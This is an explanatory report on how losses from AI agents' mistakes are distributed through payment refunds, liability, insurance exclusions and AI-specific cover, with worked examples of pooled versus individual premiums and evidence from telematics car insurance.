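Neither the survey nor the diary records which card people give to an agent. Someone with both a debit card and a credit card might choose debit to avoid getting into debt, or credit to earn rewards. The data also don't show how often disputes over agents' mistakes succeed. If they rarely do, having a credit card makes little difference to this kind of loss.

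Debit cards also limit losses to the account balance, unless the bank allows an overdraft. An agent cannot spend $3,000 from an account that holds $400, but it can charge that amount to a credit card. A user who then loses the dispute and cannot pay the bill will owe interest, about $660 over a year at a 22% rate. However, a debit card user who does have $3,000 loses it immediately. The evidence supports the claim that poorer users have weaker refund rights, but not yet that they lose more money.

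### A proposed guarantee for agents' transactions

Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, propose a way to compensate users that would not depend on the means of payment. Their Agentic Risk Standard sets rules for holding and releasing money while an agent does a job. The researchers come from Microsoft Research, Columbia, Google DeepMind, Stanford and elsewhere. Some work for companies building payment systems for agents, and those companies could profit if the standard is widely adopted.

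Each job begins with a signed agreement that defines the task, the payment, the deadlines and the test for success. If the user risks only the agent's fee, as with a report or a set of slides, a third party holds the fee in escrow until the work passes the test. Escrow is not enough when the agent must spend the user's money before anyone can check the result. For these jobs the standard adds an underwriter, which charges a premium and promises to reimburse the user if the agent fails in a way the agreement covers. The underwriter can require the company running the agent to post collateral, which the company forfeits after a covered failure.

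For the $3,000 tickets, the agreement might specify flights in June and require the company to post $1,000 as collateral. If the agent books July, the underwriter pays the user $3,000 and keeps the collateral, so it loses $2,000. If this happens on one booking in 1,000, the underwriter's expected loss is $2 per booking, and it would charge that plus its expenses and profit. Most people who can afford $3,000 of flights could afford that price.

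Hua and colleagues list the underwriter and the collateral as the bearers of residual risk under their standard, but underwriting is optional, so this is true only for users who have the cover. A user who declines cover still bears the loss, less whatever they can recover elsewhere. The standard also leaves the pricing method open, so an underwriter could charge everyone the same for a given task or charge more to users whose past jobs went wrong.

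The researchers tested the design in a simulation of users, agent companies and underwriters, but they supplied the failure risks themselves, so the results cannot show what real cover would cost. Chandler Fang, a co-author who founded one of the companies involved, told Lichtenberg that working out the risk of different uses would need further models and research.

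## Which AI accidents insurers will cover, and for whom

Until recently, insurers covered many AI accidents without having decided to. A business with a commercial general liability policy can call on its insurer when it is liable for injuring someone, damaging their property or defaming them, and most such policies contained no mention of AI. If a garden centre's chatbot told a customer to mix two chemicals that give off toxic gas, the insurer would pay just as it would if a shop assistant had given the advice. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI", as Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?*

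US courts tend to side with the policyholder when a policy's wording is ambiguous. Trout wrote in 2025 that brokers expected existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI loss that had occurred by then. Insurers rarely asked about AI, so a builder who never used it paid the same premium as one who used it on every job. If AI led to more claims, builders who avoided it were subsidizing those who used it.

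*Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may come from policies that were not designed to cover them. The figure is from *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI agents and so benefits when companies doubt their existing cover.

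Insurers have good reasons to end silent cover. Lyons gives the example of a factory's AI vision system that passes a whole run of faulty products before anyone notices, so the insurer faces thousands of identical claims instead of one. The size of a claim is also hard to predict. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that false statements by AI systems cost Air Canada C$812 in one case and led to a $110 million claim against Google in another.

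### Three optional exclusions

Most US general liability insurers build their policies on standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which belongs to the data company Verisk. In January 2026, three ISO exclusions for generative AI took effect. They are optional, and an insurer adopts one by attaching it to a customer's policy. The table follows the descriptions in Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from a trade association of insurance agents:

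| Form | Policy it modifies | Cover it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

Personal and advertising injury includes defamation and invasion of privacy. Products and completed operations insurance covers harm from goods a business has sold or work it has finished, such as a new roof that leaks.

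All three forms define generative AI as a machine-based system, trained on data, that can create "content or responses", including text, images, audio, video or code. A chatbot clearly fits this definition, but the factory's vision system might not, because it only accepts or rejects parts. An insurer could still argue that a rejection is a response.

The exclusions apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, a phrase that could cover very loose connections. Rosanes (2026) reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that a contractor who used AI for a single estimate might lose cover for a later claim on that project. The law firm Lathrop GPM warns that incidental use may be enough to trigger the exclusions, but adds that policyholders still have strong arguments for cover. Alana McMullin, a partner at the firm, told Insurance Journal that no leading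 case yet shows how courts will read the exclusions.

None of the three forms would affect the user with the wrong tickets, because general liability insurance does not normally cover purely financial losses. The travel site would need errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, which covers money that clients lose through a firm's mistakes. For E&O and some other policies, the insurer W. R. Berkley has written an "absolute" exclusion that applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that this wording could let an insurer refuse a claim merely because the claimant alleged that AI was involved.

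More exclusions may follow. According to CSIS, Verisk confirmed in July 2026 that it was drafting some for AI agents.

### Many filings, few known policies

Insurers generally have to file new policy forms with state regulators. Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace for contractors, found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. It had found none in mid-2025. An insurer that files the same form in 30 states creates 30 records, and a record in force means only that the insurer may use the form.

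Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* uses data from the research firm Insuraviews and lists Liberty Mutual, Great American, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and CNA among the leading filers. CSIS adds Chubb, AIG, Tokio Marine, W. R. Berkley and Fairfax, and counts more than 60 insurers that filed in 2026. AIG has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion.

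Regulators have seldom objected. They approved more than 80% of the requests from large insurers, with Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approving the most, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Insuraviews found a lower approval rate, just over 41% by late April, but regulators had rejected fewer than 1% of the filings, so most of the rest were probably still pending. If so, regulators had approved more than 97% of the filings they had decided.

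The number of customers with an exclusion in their policy is unknown. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. The broker Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* describes CG 40 47 as "beginning to appear" on policies. In September, most insurers' policies still did not mention AI, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026).

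Insurers often file exclusion forms so that they have the option of using them later, and they may then apply an exclusion only to customers who seem especially risky. McMullin expects insurers to adopt the exclusions quickly, but thinks they also have a reason to hold back, because a business that uses AI every day may move to an insurer that still covers AI risks. About 40% of the AI exclusions in the Insuraviews data were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a claim exceeds the limit of the main policy. If insurers use these exclusions first, people with very large losses will be the first to notice.

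### What large firms can buy

Several insurers now sell cover specifically for AI, almost all of it to businesses. Munich Re has done so since 2018. It agrees with the customer on a target for a model, such as an error rate of 2%, and pays if the model does worse. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this insurance backs a performance guarantee that the seller of the model gives its own customers. A buyer of the model could then get money back without showing that anyone was careless.

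AIUC offers up to $50 million of cover for failures by AI agents and ties it to an audit against its own safety standard, AIUC-1. When the company launched, Fortune (2025) described its plan as combining insurance, audits and certification. Armilla, which sells policies on behalf of insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, offers up to $25 million of cover for problems such as false outputs and underperforming models.

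Testudo began selling cover in January 2026, mainly to medium-sized and large companies that use other firms' generative AI. It planned to turn away AI developers and firms that customise models. Its policy covers third parties' financial losses as well as injuries and property damage, so it could pay out if a customer lost money by following advice from a company's chatbot. Testudo promised not to require invasive audits, which makes the policy easier to buy but gives the insurer less information about the risk.

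None of these sellers appears to publish its prices. CSIS cites a survey of 600 people who make decisions about corporate insurance, conducted by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank. More than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for explicit cover of generative AI. That shows demand, but an insurer might charge far more than an extra 10%.

Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI risks against 26 products, older policy types and exclusions. They could classify 461 of the 1,430 pairings. Insurers advertised cover in 53% of those, excluded the risk in 20% and left unclear whether they would cover it in the rest. They relied largely on public marketing material, so Leung and colleagues treat the 53% as an upper bound. They found no product designed for the losses that would build up across many insurers if one widely used model failed.

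The largest AI companies need more cover than insurers will sell them. CSIS cites reports that OpenAI could obtain at most $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their parent company. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* also suggests captives for businesses with gaps between their policies. However, a captive needs capital that a small shop can't spare.

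### When a small business cannot pay

Small businesses are more exposed to the exclusions and have fewer ways to replace the cover. Of the 4,078 filing records, 97% were for types of insurance that contractors and other small businesses commonly buy. Trades Coverage found no replacement from an "admitted" insurer, meaning one that a state has licensed and whose customers a state fund protects if it fails. However, Leung and colleagues list an AI liability policy for small businesses that HSB, part of Munich Re, launched in March 2026. Trades Coverage either missed this policy or did not count it as a replacement.

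Some AI cover also excludes businesses that only use services such as ChatGPT. AXA XL's generative AI cover, for example, is for companies that develop or deploy their own models. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to insurers, says in Hinton (2026), *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, that most companies have not bought AI-specific policies.

The exclusion matters most to people the business harms. Consider a contractor who asks a chatbot what size of beam a deck needs and follows its wrong answer. The deck collapses and breaks the customer's hip, which leads to $110,000 in hospital bills and $40,000 in lost wages. The contractor and the company have $30,000 between them that a court could seize. The customer has no health insurance or sick pay, and hires a lawyer who takes a third of whatever they recover. With these invented figures, and ignoring any award for pain, the customer's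 position is:

| | Contractor's insurer pays | AI exclusion applies |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Cost of claiming | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Compensation received | $150,000 | $30,000 |
| **Cost borne by the customer** | **$50,000** | **$130,000** |

The exclusion costs the customer $80,000, though they never agreed to it and probably didn't know about it. They have a valid claim for $150,000 in both columns, but they can't collect more from a judgment-proof contractor than the contractor owns.

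The real outcome could be worse. A general liability insurer normally pays for its policyholder's legal defence, but not if an exclusion clearly applies, so the contractor might spend the $30,000 on a lawyer. The injured customer might not find a lawyer, because a $10,000 fee is small for a case that needs an engineer's testimony, and would then bear the full $150,000.

A customer with better insurance of their own would lose much less. If their health plan limited their share of the bills to $8,000 and their employer kept paying their wages, they would lose $8,000 even if they didn't sue anyone. Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes, would pay the hospital bills of the poorest customers in most states. People who earn slightly too much for Medicaid and have neither health insurance nor sick pay are the worst placed.

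Large clients can protect themselves in advance. A hotel chain that commissions a deck would routinely ask for proof of insurance, and its lawyers might look for AI exclusions, but few homeowners would know to look for them.

CSIS describes the result as a "regressive distribution of AI risk". AI developers limit what they owe their business customers, large businesses negotiate or buy special cover, and much of the remaining risk falls on small firms and consumers. The contracts and coverage limits support this account, but they do not show how losses are distributed by household income, since a small firm's customers may be rich or poor.

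### Cover for individuals

No insurer appears to sell individuals a policy that would refund $3,000 of tickets that an AI agent booked for the wrong month. Home insurers offer add-ons for cyberattacks and online fraud, but an agent misreading a date is neither. Big “I” also reports that some home insurance policies in some states exclude personal injury, such as defamation, that arises from AI-generated content. An insurer could therefore refuse to pay if a homeowner posts a false AI-written accusation about a neighbour.

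Some travel insurers sell cover for cancelling a trip for any reason, which typically refunds 50–75% of the cost, or $1,500 to $2,250 for the wrong tickets. The traveller usually has to buy it within a few weeks of booking, and may not have noticed an agent's mistake by then. It also costs considerably more than ordinary travel insurance, so few people would buy it just in case an agent chose the wrong month.

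Car insurance is the clearest early case of a consumer premium that depends on how a person uses AI. In January 2026 the US insurer Lemonade launched a policy for Tesla drivers in Arizona, with Oregon due to follow. It charges about 50% less per mile when Tesla's Full Self-Driving software is driving under the owner's supervision. Lemonade uses the car's data to tell when the software is in control, a form of telematics, or monitoring how customers drive. To qualify, a car needs the Hardware 4 computer, which Tesla began installing in 2023.

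Suppose a driver covers 10,000 miles a year at 6 cents a mile, and the software drives half of them. The discount saves $150. Tesla charged $99 a month for the software in early 2026, or $1,188 a year, so the saving alone would not justify subscribing. The cheapest new Tesla cost about $37,000 at the time, and even a careful driver with a ten-year-old car cannot get the discount. Buyers of new cars tend to have above-average incomes, so the discount probably goes mostly to better-off drivers.

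The discount could still be actuarially fair if the software does halve the cost of claims. Safer driving would also benefit cyclists and pedestrians of any income.

### Developer or user?

The US government increasingly favours using liability to control AI. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, October 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, wanted developers to be financially responsible for the safety of their products. They argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules. President Trump said the Justice Department should intervene if models got out of hand.

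On 9 October the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and to remedy any harm. It issued the warning after Anthropic disclosed a breach, but did not say what would happen to companies that disobeyed. Legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability law might be too weak for the federal government to hold anyone accountable for what AI agents do.

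Courts also have not settled how to divide liability between the developer and the user, whose instructions and settings affect what the system does. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that each will blame the other. A business using an agent might say that it was faulty, and the developer might reply that the business configured it badly or gave it too much access.

This division could matter a lot to the customer with the broken hip. If a court held the chatbot's developer 40% responsible, the customer could collect $60,000 from the developer and $30,000 from the contractor. After paying the lawyer a third, they would bear $90,000 of the cost instead of $130,000. In a state that lets them collect the entire judgment from either defendant, they would bear $50,000, the same as if the contractor had been insured. The developer's liability cap would not apply to the customer, who never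 accepted the developer's terms. But the developer would argue that the contractor alone was at fault for trusting a chatbot with a structural calculation.

Relying on liability works better for injured people if courts are willing to hold developers responsible. If courts put most of the responsibility on users, many of those who owe compensation will be small businesses without the assets or insurance to pay it.

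### Can insurers make AI safer?

Insurers could also reduce the number of accidents. Suppose an engineer would check the contractor's beam for $1,000 and lower the chance of a collapse by one percentage point. The check would prevent $1,500 of expected harm, so it is worth doing. But a contractor with only $30,000 to lose would save $300, and so has little financial reason to pay for it. An insurer liable for the full $150,000 would save $1,500 and could make the check a condition of cover.

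Insurers have helped shape safety standards in other industries. CSIS notes that fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and that many state and local governments later wrote its safety codes into law. Car insurers funded the crash-testing institute whose ratings have influenced vehicle design for decades. AIUC hopes its audits will do something similar for AI agents. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* argues that insurers should require good risk management as a condition of full cover instead of excluding AI.

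But insurance improves safety only if the insurer's precautions outweigh moral hazard. Trout collects examples of insurers that failed to do this. Some underpriced risks to win customers, and others encouraged box-ticking that protected a company from liability without making it safer. Checks also cost money, so an insurer that collects $1,000 a year from a contractor cannot send an engineer to every job.

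Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. A 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, as summarised by CSIS, found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and did little to enforce good security. They arguably helped finance criminals by reimbursing ransom payments. CSIS replies that those insurers lacked shared data on incidents and reliable ways to inspect their customers' systems. It wants governments to build both for AI, which implies that insurers are unlikely to do so on their own.

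Trout is more optimistic about insuring catastrophes. AI companies competing for customers may neglect safety research, and founders may underestimate the chance of a disaster. He does not expect insurers to correct this unless the law requires developers to buy cover, ideally from one specialised insurer, perhaps a mutual owned by the developers. Trout works for AIUC, though his proposal would not obviously favour it.

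Trout sees much less potential for insurers to prevent accidents that are frequent and small or that harm a company's own customers. Companies already have a commercial reason to avoid these, because dissatisfied customers can leave. Wrong tickets are accidents of both kinds, so on his account the pressure to prevent them would have to come mainly from customers. Customers can apply that pressure only if they know how often each agent gets a booking wrong.

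## What individual pricing does to a shared pool

An insurer covering individuals for AI accidents would have to decide whether to charge everyone the same premium. Some proposals already favour individual pricing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) recommends that companies selling agents' work charge for each use and add a liability premium that is higher for tasks whose results are harder to check. A company that runs the agent can watch the risk build up and adjust the price, whereas a traditional insurer would have to rely on past claims.

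### One hundred users

Suppose 100 users each risk losing $10,000 to an AI accident. For 80 of them, the chance is 1% a year, so each has an expected annual loss of $100. The other 20 have a 5% chance, so each has an expected annual loss of $500. The insurer covers the whole loss and, for simplicity, has no other costs and makes no profit.

| | Each of 80 low-risk users | Each of 20 high-risk users | Total collected |
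|---|---|---|---|
| Shared premium | $180 | $180 | $18,000 |
| Separate premiums | $100 | $500 | $18,000 |
| Change | −$80 | +$320 | $0 |

Under the shared premium, low-risk users subsidize high-risk users by $6,400. Separate premiums end this subsidy but don't by themselves prevent any accidents.

Whether this hurts poorer people depends on how many of them are in the high-risk group. If 40 of the 100 users are poor, separate premiums change what they pay as follows:

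| Poor users at high risk | Poor users at low risk | Average change for the 40 poor users | Average change for the other 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | +$70 | −$47 |
| 8 | 32 | $0 | $0 |
| 4 | 36 | −$40 | +$27 |

The average change for the poor is $400 multiplied by the gap between the share of poor users at high risk and the 20% share among all users. In the first row, the gap is 17.5 percentage points, so the average change is $70. These shares depend on risk as the insurer measures it, so if its model wrongly rates poor users as risky, they pay more even though they have no more accidents than anyone else. This can happen even if the insurer doesn't know their incomes, because other data, such as credit history, may track income.

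The averages also hide large differences. The poor as a group pay no more in the second row, but eight of them still pay an extra $320, or 0.8% of a $40,000 income.

Nobody knows which AI users would subsidise which under a flat premium. In a simulation in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, a flat price made customers with little at stake overpay by $17,000 to $20,000 per job, while customers who used agents for financial work received subsidies of up to $55,000. The simulated customers were businesses, but households could show the same pattern. If richer people let agents manage larger sums, a flat premium would make poorer users subsidise them.

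### When people drop their cover

Some high-risk users will not pay $500. If half of them, ten users, drop their cover, the pool's expected yearly losses fall by $5,000. Together the ten save $5,000 in premiums, but there is about a 40% chance each year that at least one of them has an uninsured $10,000 accident.

If the agent lost the user's own money, the user bears the loss. If it harmed a third party, that person, like the contractor's customer with the broken hip, bears whatever the user cannot pay.

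A shared premium leads to adverse selection. If 40 of the 80 low-risk users leave, the premium rises from $180 to $233, and if all 80 leave, it reaches $500.

University of Kent's *Why insurance works better with some adverse selection* proposes judging such outcomes by "loss coverage", the share of everyone's expected losses that insurance covers. Applied to the 100 users, it gives:

| | People insured | Expected loss insured | Loss coverage |
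|---|---|---|---|
| Separate premiums, 10 high-risk users leave | 90 | $13,000 | 72% |
| Shared premium, 40 low-risk users leave | 60 | $14,000 | 78% |
| Shared premium, all 80 low-risk users leave | 20 | $10,000 | 56% |

A shared premium can cover more of the losses than individual pricing while insuring fewer people, because the people most likely to need the money stay insured. In this example, it covers more if more than 30 low-risk users stay and no high-risk users leave. *Insurance loss coverage and demand elasticities* derives general conditions for this from how strongly each group responds to price, and suggests that these conditions may be realistic for some insurance markets. But loss coverage gives little weight to the 40 low-risk users who left, even if all of them would gladly have paid $100.

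### Why competition splits the pool

*Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) showed why competing insurers struggle to keep a shared price. In its model, customers know their own risk but insurers do not, and each customer can buy only one policy.

Suppose every insurer sells full cover for $180. A new insurer could offer slightly less cover for a lower price. Low-risk users would switch, since they rarely claim, while high-risk users would keep the fuller policy. The new insurer would profit and the others would lose money, so the shared policy could not last.

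If the market settles at all, high-risk users buy full cover for $500. Low-risk users pay a low rate but can buy only partial cover, because high-risk users would also want a generous policy at that rate. For example, if every user has $40,000 a year and no savings, and losing a given percentage of income hurts equally at any income (a common assumption in economics), a low-risk user could insure only about $1,300 of the $10,000 loss, for about $13.

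Personal data removes the need for this restriction. Rothschild and Stiglitz note that if insurers know each customer's risk, the market divides into separate markets, each with full cover at its own price. Low-risk users could fully insure for $100, and high-risk users would still pay $500. Individual pricing costs high-risk users an extra $320 only if something other than competition, such as a law requiring one price, had kept the pool together.

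Without such a law, a $180 premium may not last. Einav and Finkelstein (2011), in *Selection in Insurance Markets*, explain that a cautious person will pay more than their expected loss for certainty. Under the same assumption about income, a low-risk user with $40,000 would pay at most $115, and one with $200,000 at most $103, because a $10,000 loss would hurt the richer user less. The better-off low-risk users are therefore the first to leave as a shared premium rises above $100. Separate premiums keep both insured, which is a large part of the efficiency case for individual pricing.

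Finer pricing can also leave some people uninsured. In an example by Einav and Finkelstein, 60% of customers are women who each cost $5 to insure, 10% are men who cost $20, and 30% are men who cost $4 and will pay up to $7.50. At a shared price of $6.20, everyone buys. If insurers can price by sex but cannot tell the two groups of men apart, women pay $5 and the average cost for men is $8. That is more than the low-cost men will pay, so the customers who cost the least to insure go uninsured. An AI insurer that priced by device but could not see how people used their agents might cause the same problem.

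Low-risk people may be more eager to buy insurance, because someone who worries about AI may both check everything an agent does and want cover. Trout points out that this weakens the usual case for compulsory insurance, which might then transfer money from worriers to the overconfident. Their eagerness equally weakens the claim that insurers need individual pricing to keep careful customers.

The outcome also depends on the model's rules. Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko let insurers and customers choose what information to disclose, and found that a stable outcome always exists. With two types of customer, everyone buys some cover at a shared price, and high-risk customers buy more at their own rate. So competition can preserve a partial pool under some conditions.

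### Information that destroys insurance

A pool can also survive because nobody knows who is risky. AI users may be close to this position now, since most don't know how often their agent will make an expensive mistake. If none of the 100 users knew which group they were in, each would see a 1.8% chance of losing $10,000. Under the same assumption as before, a user with $40,000 a year would pay up to $207 for cover, so all of them would accept the $180 premium.

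Suppose a test reveals everyone's group before they buy. Each user has an 80% chance of a $100 premium and a 20% chance of a $500 one. The average premium is still $180 and accidents are just as common, but users now face a risk that the insurance cannot cover. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, called this "distributive risk" and showed that cautious people would pay to keep such information from coming out before they trade. Economists now call this the Hirshleifer effect.

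In this example the effect is small. A user with $40,000 would pay only about 30 cents a year to stop the test. If the assumption applies instead to money left after rent and food, someone with $3,000 left would pay nearly $5. The effect would be much larger if insurers refused to cover anyone with a bad result.

Hirshleifer also recognised that information can help people make better decisions, and that this gain may outweigh the added risk. *The Two Faces of Information* examines a similar trade-off, in which public information lets people protect themselves against shocks but leaves less risk that they can share through insurance. Even free and accurate information can therefore make society worse off.

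Making the test voluntary may not protect anyone. If low-risk users can get a $100 premium by sending an insurer their agents' activity logs, the insurer will infer that people who refuse are high-risk and charge them $500. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) finds that optional disclosure can make insurance much more efficient if customers can reveal part of the evidence. But customers may end up having to reveal everything, and then a ban on disclosure might serve them better.

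### The risk of a higher premium next year

Even a low-risk user may want a shared premium because it protects them against reclassification risk, the risk that bad news about a customer raises their future premiums. An AI user might develop a disability that makes checking an agent's work harder, or the insurer might conclude from one expensive mistake that the user is careless. An update to a widely used model could raise the premiums of thousands of people at once.

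The best measurements come from health insurance. In *Equilibria in Health Exchanges*, Handel, Hendel and Whinston (2015) used three years of claims and plan choices from a large employer to simulate a market with two plans, covering about 90% and 60% of medical costs. When insurers had to ignore health in setting prices, adverse selection drove everyone into the less generous plan. A person with a steady income would have paid $619 a year to be able to get the more generous plan at its average cost for the whole population.

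When insurers could price by four levels of health, more people bought the better plan, but those whose health declined paid much more. Someone with typical risk aversion would have paid $3,082 a year from age 25 to 65 to avoid this pricing, about five times the cost of adverse selection. The gap narrowed for people whose incomes rose with age, because pricing by health made insurance cheaper while they were young and earning less.

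This result doesn't apply directly to AI. Handel and colleagues assumed in their main analysis that everyone bought a plan, so healthy people could not leave the market. Medical costs in their data also averaged roughly $6,000 a year, compared with an expected loss of $180 for the AI users. Reclassification risk would matter as much for AI only if accidents became far more expensive.

Insurers could in principle sell protection against being reclassified. If a low-risk user had a 2% chance of paying $500 a year instead of $100 for the next ten years, that protection would cost about $80. But the insurer would have to predict how risky agents will be ten years from now, even though their makers release new versions every few months.

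### Risk that a user can control

Individual pricing helps most when users can reduce their own risk. Suppose ten of the 20 high-risk users are risky only because they let agents spend without a limit, and setting one would cut each one's annual chance of an accident from 5% to 1%. Each limit would prevent $400 of expected loss a year. A user who sets one saves the full $400 with separate premiums but only $4 with a shared premium, because the saving is split equally among everyone in the pool.

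The other ten might use an agent that works badly in their language, have a disability that makes its output hard to check, or own a phone too old for the latest model. They can do little or nothing to become safer in response to a higher premium, so it mostly moves money from them to other users.

An insurer could treat the two kinds of risk differently by charging $400 extra to anyone who refuses a spending limit and sharing the remaining cost equally. If all ten reckless users accept limits, expected losses fall from $18,000 to $14,000 and each of the 100 users pays $140. Everyone pays less than the original $180, including the ten who cannot reduce their risk. The other 90 still pay $40 more than their expected loss, so some might leave if another insurer offered them cover for $100.

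Many risks are only partly under a user's control. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) tested AI agents in seven bargaining games, with and without a simulated user. Substantive input from the user raised the agent's payout by 13.7% on average, and an initial consultation alone produced about half that gain. A user who was present but contributed nothing made no difference. The games measured bargaining success rather than accidents, but they suggest that careful instructions can improve results. Someone with two jobs may not have time to give such instructions.

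In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), buyers whose agents used weaker models paid roughly 2% more than buyers whose agents matched the seller's, or $60 more on a $3,000 purchase. A user could avoid this loss by paying for a stronger model, but some people can't afford one, and a premium based on the model would penalise them for that.

People may not always respond to higher prices by taking more care. Telematics car insurance provides some evidence on how much they respond.

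### Prices between separate and shared

*α-Fair Insurance Pricing* (Zhang, Liu and Shi, 2026) proposes a scale between fully separate and fully shared premiums. It divides the facts about a customer into ordinary ones, which insurers may use freely to set prices, and sensitive ones, such as sex, whose effect on prices regulators may want to limit. Among people who are alike in every ordinary respect, the lowest premium must be at least α times the highest. If α is 0, insurers can charge fully separate premiums, and if α is 1, everyone in the group pays the same.

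The method then looks for the premiums closest to actual losses, measured by average squared error, that satisfy this rule and bring in at least enough to cover the group's expected losses. With two groups, and α above the ratio of their expected losses (0.2 for the 100 users), the solution is:

**high-risk premium = (α × low-risk share × low-risk expected loss + high-risk share × high-risk expected loss) ÷ (α² × low-risk share + high-risk share)**

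**low-risk premium = α × high-risk premium**

If all 100 users are alike in ordinary respects and α is 0.5, the high-risk premium is (0.5 × 0.8 × $100 + 0.2 × $500) ÷ (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.2), which is $350. The low-risk premium is $175. The last column below shows the alternative premiums if the insurer must also collect exactly $18,000:

| α | Low-risk premium | High-risk premium | Total collected | Premiums that break even |
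|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $100 | $500 | $18,000 | $100 and $500 |
| 0.5 | $175 | $350 | $21,000 | $150 and $300 |
| 0.8 | $184 | $230 | about $19,350 | $171 and $214 |
| 1 | $180 | $180 | $18,000 | $180 and $180 |

At 0.5, the basic method collects $3,000 more than the expected losses because its solvency rule sets a minimum but no maximum. At 0.8, even low-risk users pay more than the $180 shared premium. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen when low-risk people greatly outnumber high-risk people. They say their framework can include a profit target, which could prevent overcharging.

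The difference matters for poor users. If 15 of the 40 are high-risk, fully separate premiums cost the group an average of $70 more per person than a shared premium. With α at 0.5, the basic method reduces this extra cost only to $61, while the break-even version reduces it to $26.

The loss of accuracy varies. In one of Zhang and colleagues' simulations, the pricing error was more than four times as large with α at 0.8 as with α near zero, but in their health insurance data it rose by only about 3%. The choice of α may matter more as insurers adopt machine learning. In *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing*, Boonen, Fan and Quan (2026) found that a machine-learning model predicted claims more accurately than a standard statistical one but produced larger disparities on their fairness measures.

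For AI cover, a regulator could let insurers price spending limits and permissions freely and apply α to differences in language, disability or device. But the method assumes the pool's membership is fixed. With α at 0.5, even the break-even version charges low-risk users $150 for cover that costs $100 to provide. Unless the rule bound every insurer, those users would switch to one that ignored it. Even if it did, some might go without insurance.

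## What telematics car insurance shows about monitoring each customer

Car insurers used to judge a driver mainly by facts such as age, past accidents and, in many US states, credit score. In 2008 the US insurer Progressive began offering customers a device called Snapshot, which recorded how they drove. All the largest US car insurers now have programmes of this kind, known as telematics, so there is evidence on whether people take more care when an insurer monitors them, and on who pays less as a result.

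### From a journey to a premium

A telematics programme collects data through a device plugged into the car, an app on the driver's phone or the car's own electronics. The Maryland Insurance Administration's *Telematics Survey Report* (2025) describes the programmes of 16 insurers. Between them, the programmes record data including speed, braking, cornering, location, time of day, phone use, altitude and battery level.

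Software then turns the recordings into a score. Nine of the 16 insurers use a scale from 0 to 100, with 100 the best, and four calculate a discount factor directly. With a factor of 0.9, a driver who would have paid $800 pays $720. Most insurers let customers check their trips in an app, but customers often have only a short time to correct a mistake, such as a trip they took as a passenger being counted as their own driving.

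Thirteen of the insurers assess the data when the policy comes up for renewal. Many of these monitor a customer once and keep the score until the customer asks for a new assessment. DeLong (2025) writes in *Insurance Companies Claim Telematics Will Save You Money on Auto Insurance*, an article for the Consumer Federation of America, that Allstate, GEICO, Liberty Mutual, Progressive and Travelers raise premiums for poor driving. American Family, Farmers, Nationwide, State Farm and USAA say they only give discounts.

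### Do monitored people drive more carefully?

Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied more than a million customers of a large US insurer in 22 states between 2012 and 2016. The insurer invited new customers to plug in a device for up to six months. It told them it would track mileage, night driving, high speeds and harsh braking, but not exactly how these would affect the price. Drivers who joined got an average discount of 4.6%. Those who completed the programme got about 7% off later premiums on average, though a bad score could lead to a surcharge.

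Jin and Vasserman measured the effect of monitoring by comparing the same drivers' claims during and after the monitored period, then subtracting the change over the same months among drivers who had not taken part. Claims were 23% lower during monitoring than after it. The average participant used the device for only 142 days, so they estimate that monitoring for the full six months would have reduced claims by about 30%.

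The same result means that drivers became riskier again once the device was gone, so an insurer that monitors each customer once gets only a few months of extra care. The 30% figure also applies only to volunteers. Jin and Vasserman expect a smaller effect among drivers who refuse monitoring, since they may be less able to change how they drive.

Participants had fewer claims than otherwise similar drivers, and more careful driving under monitoring explained 64% of the gap. Safer drivers were also more likely to join. After the monitoring ended, participants still had 22% fewer claims than non-participants. The fifth of participants with the best scores had about 60% fewer, and the fifth with the worst scores had about 40% more. The device detected differences between drivers that age and accident records did not show.

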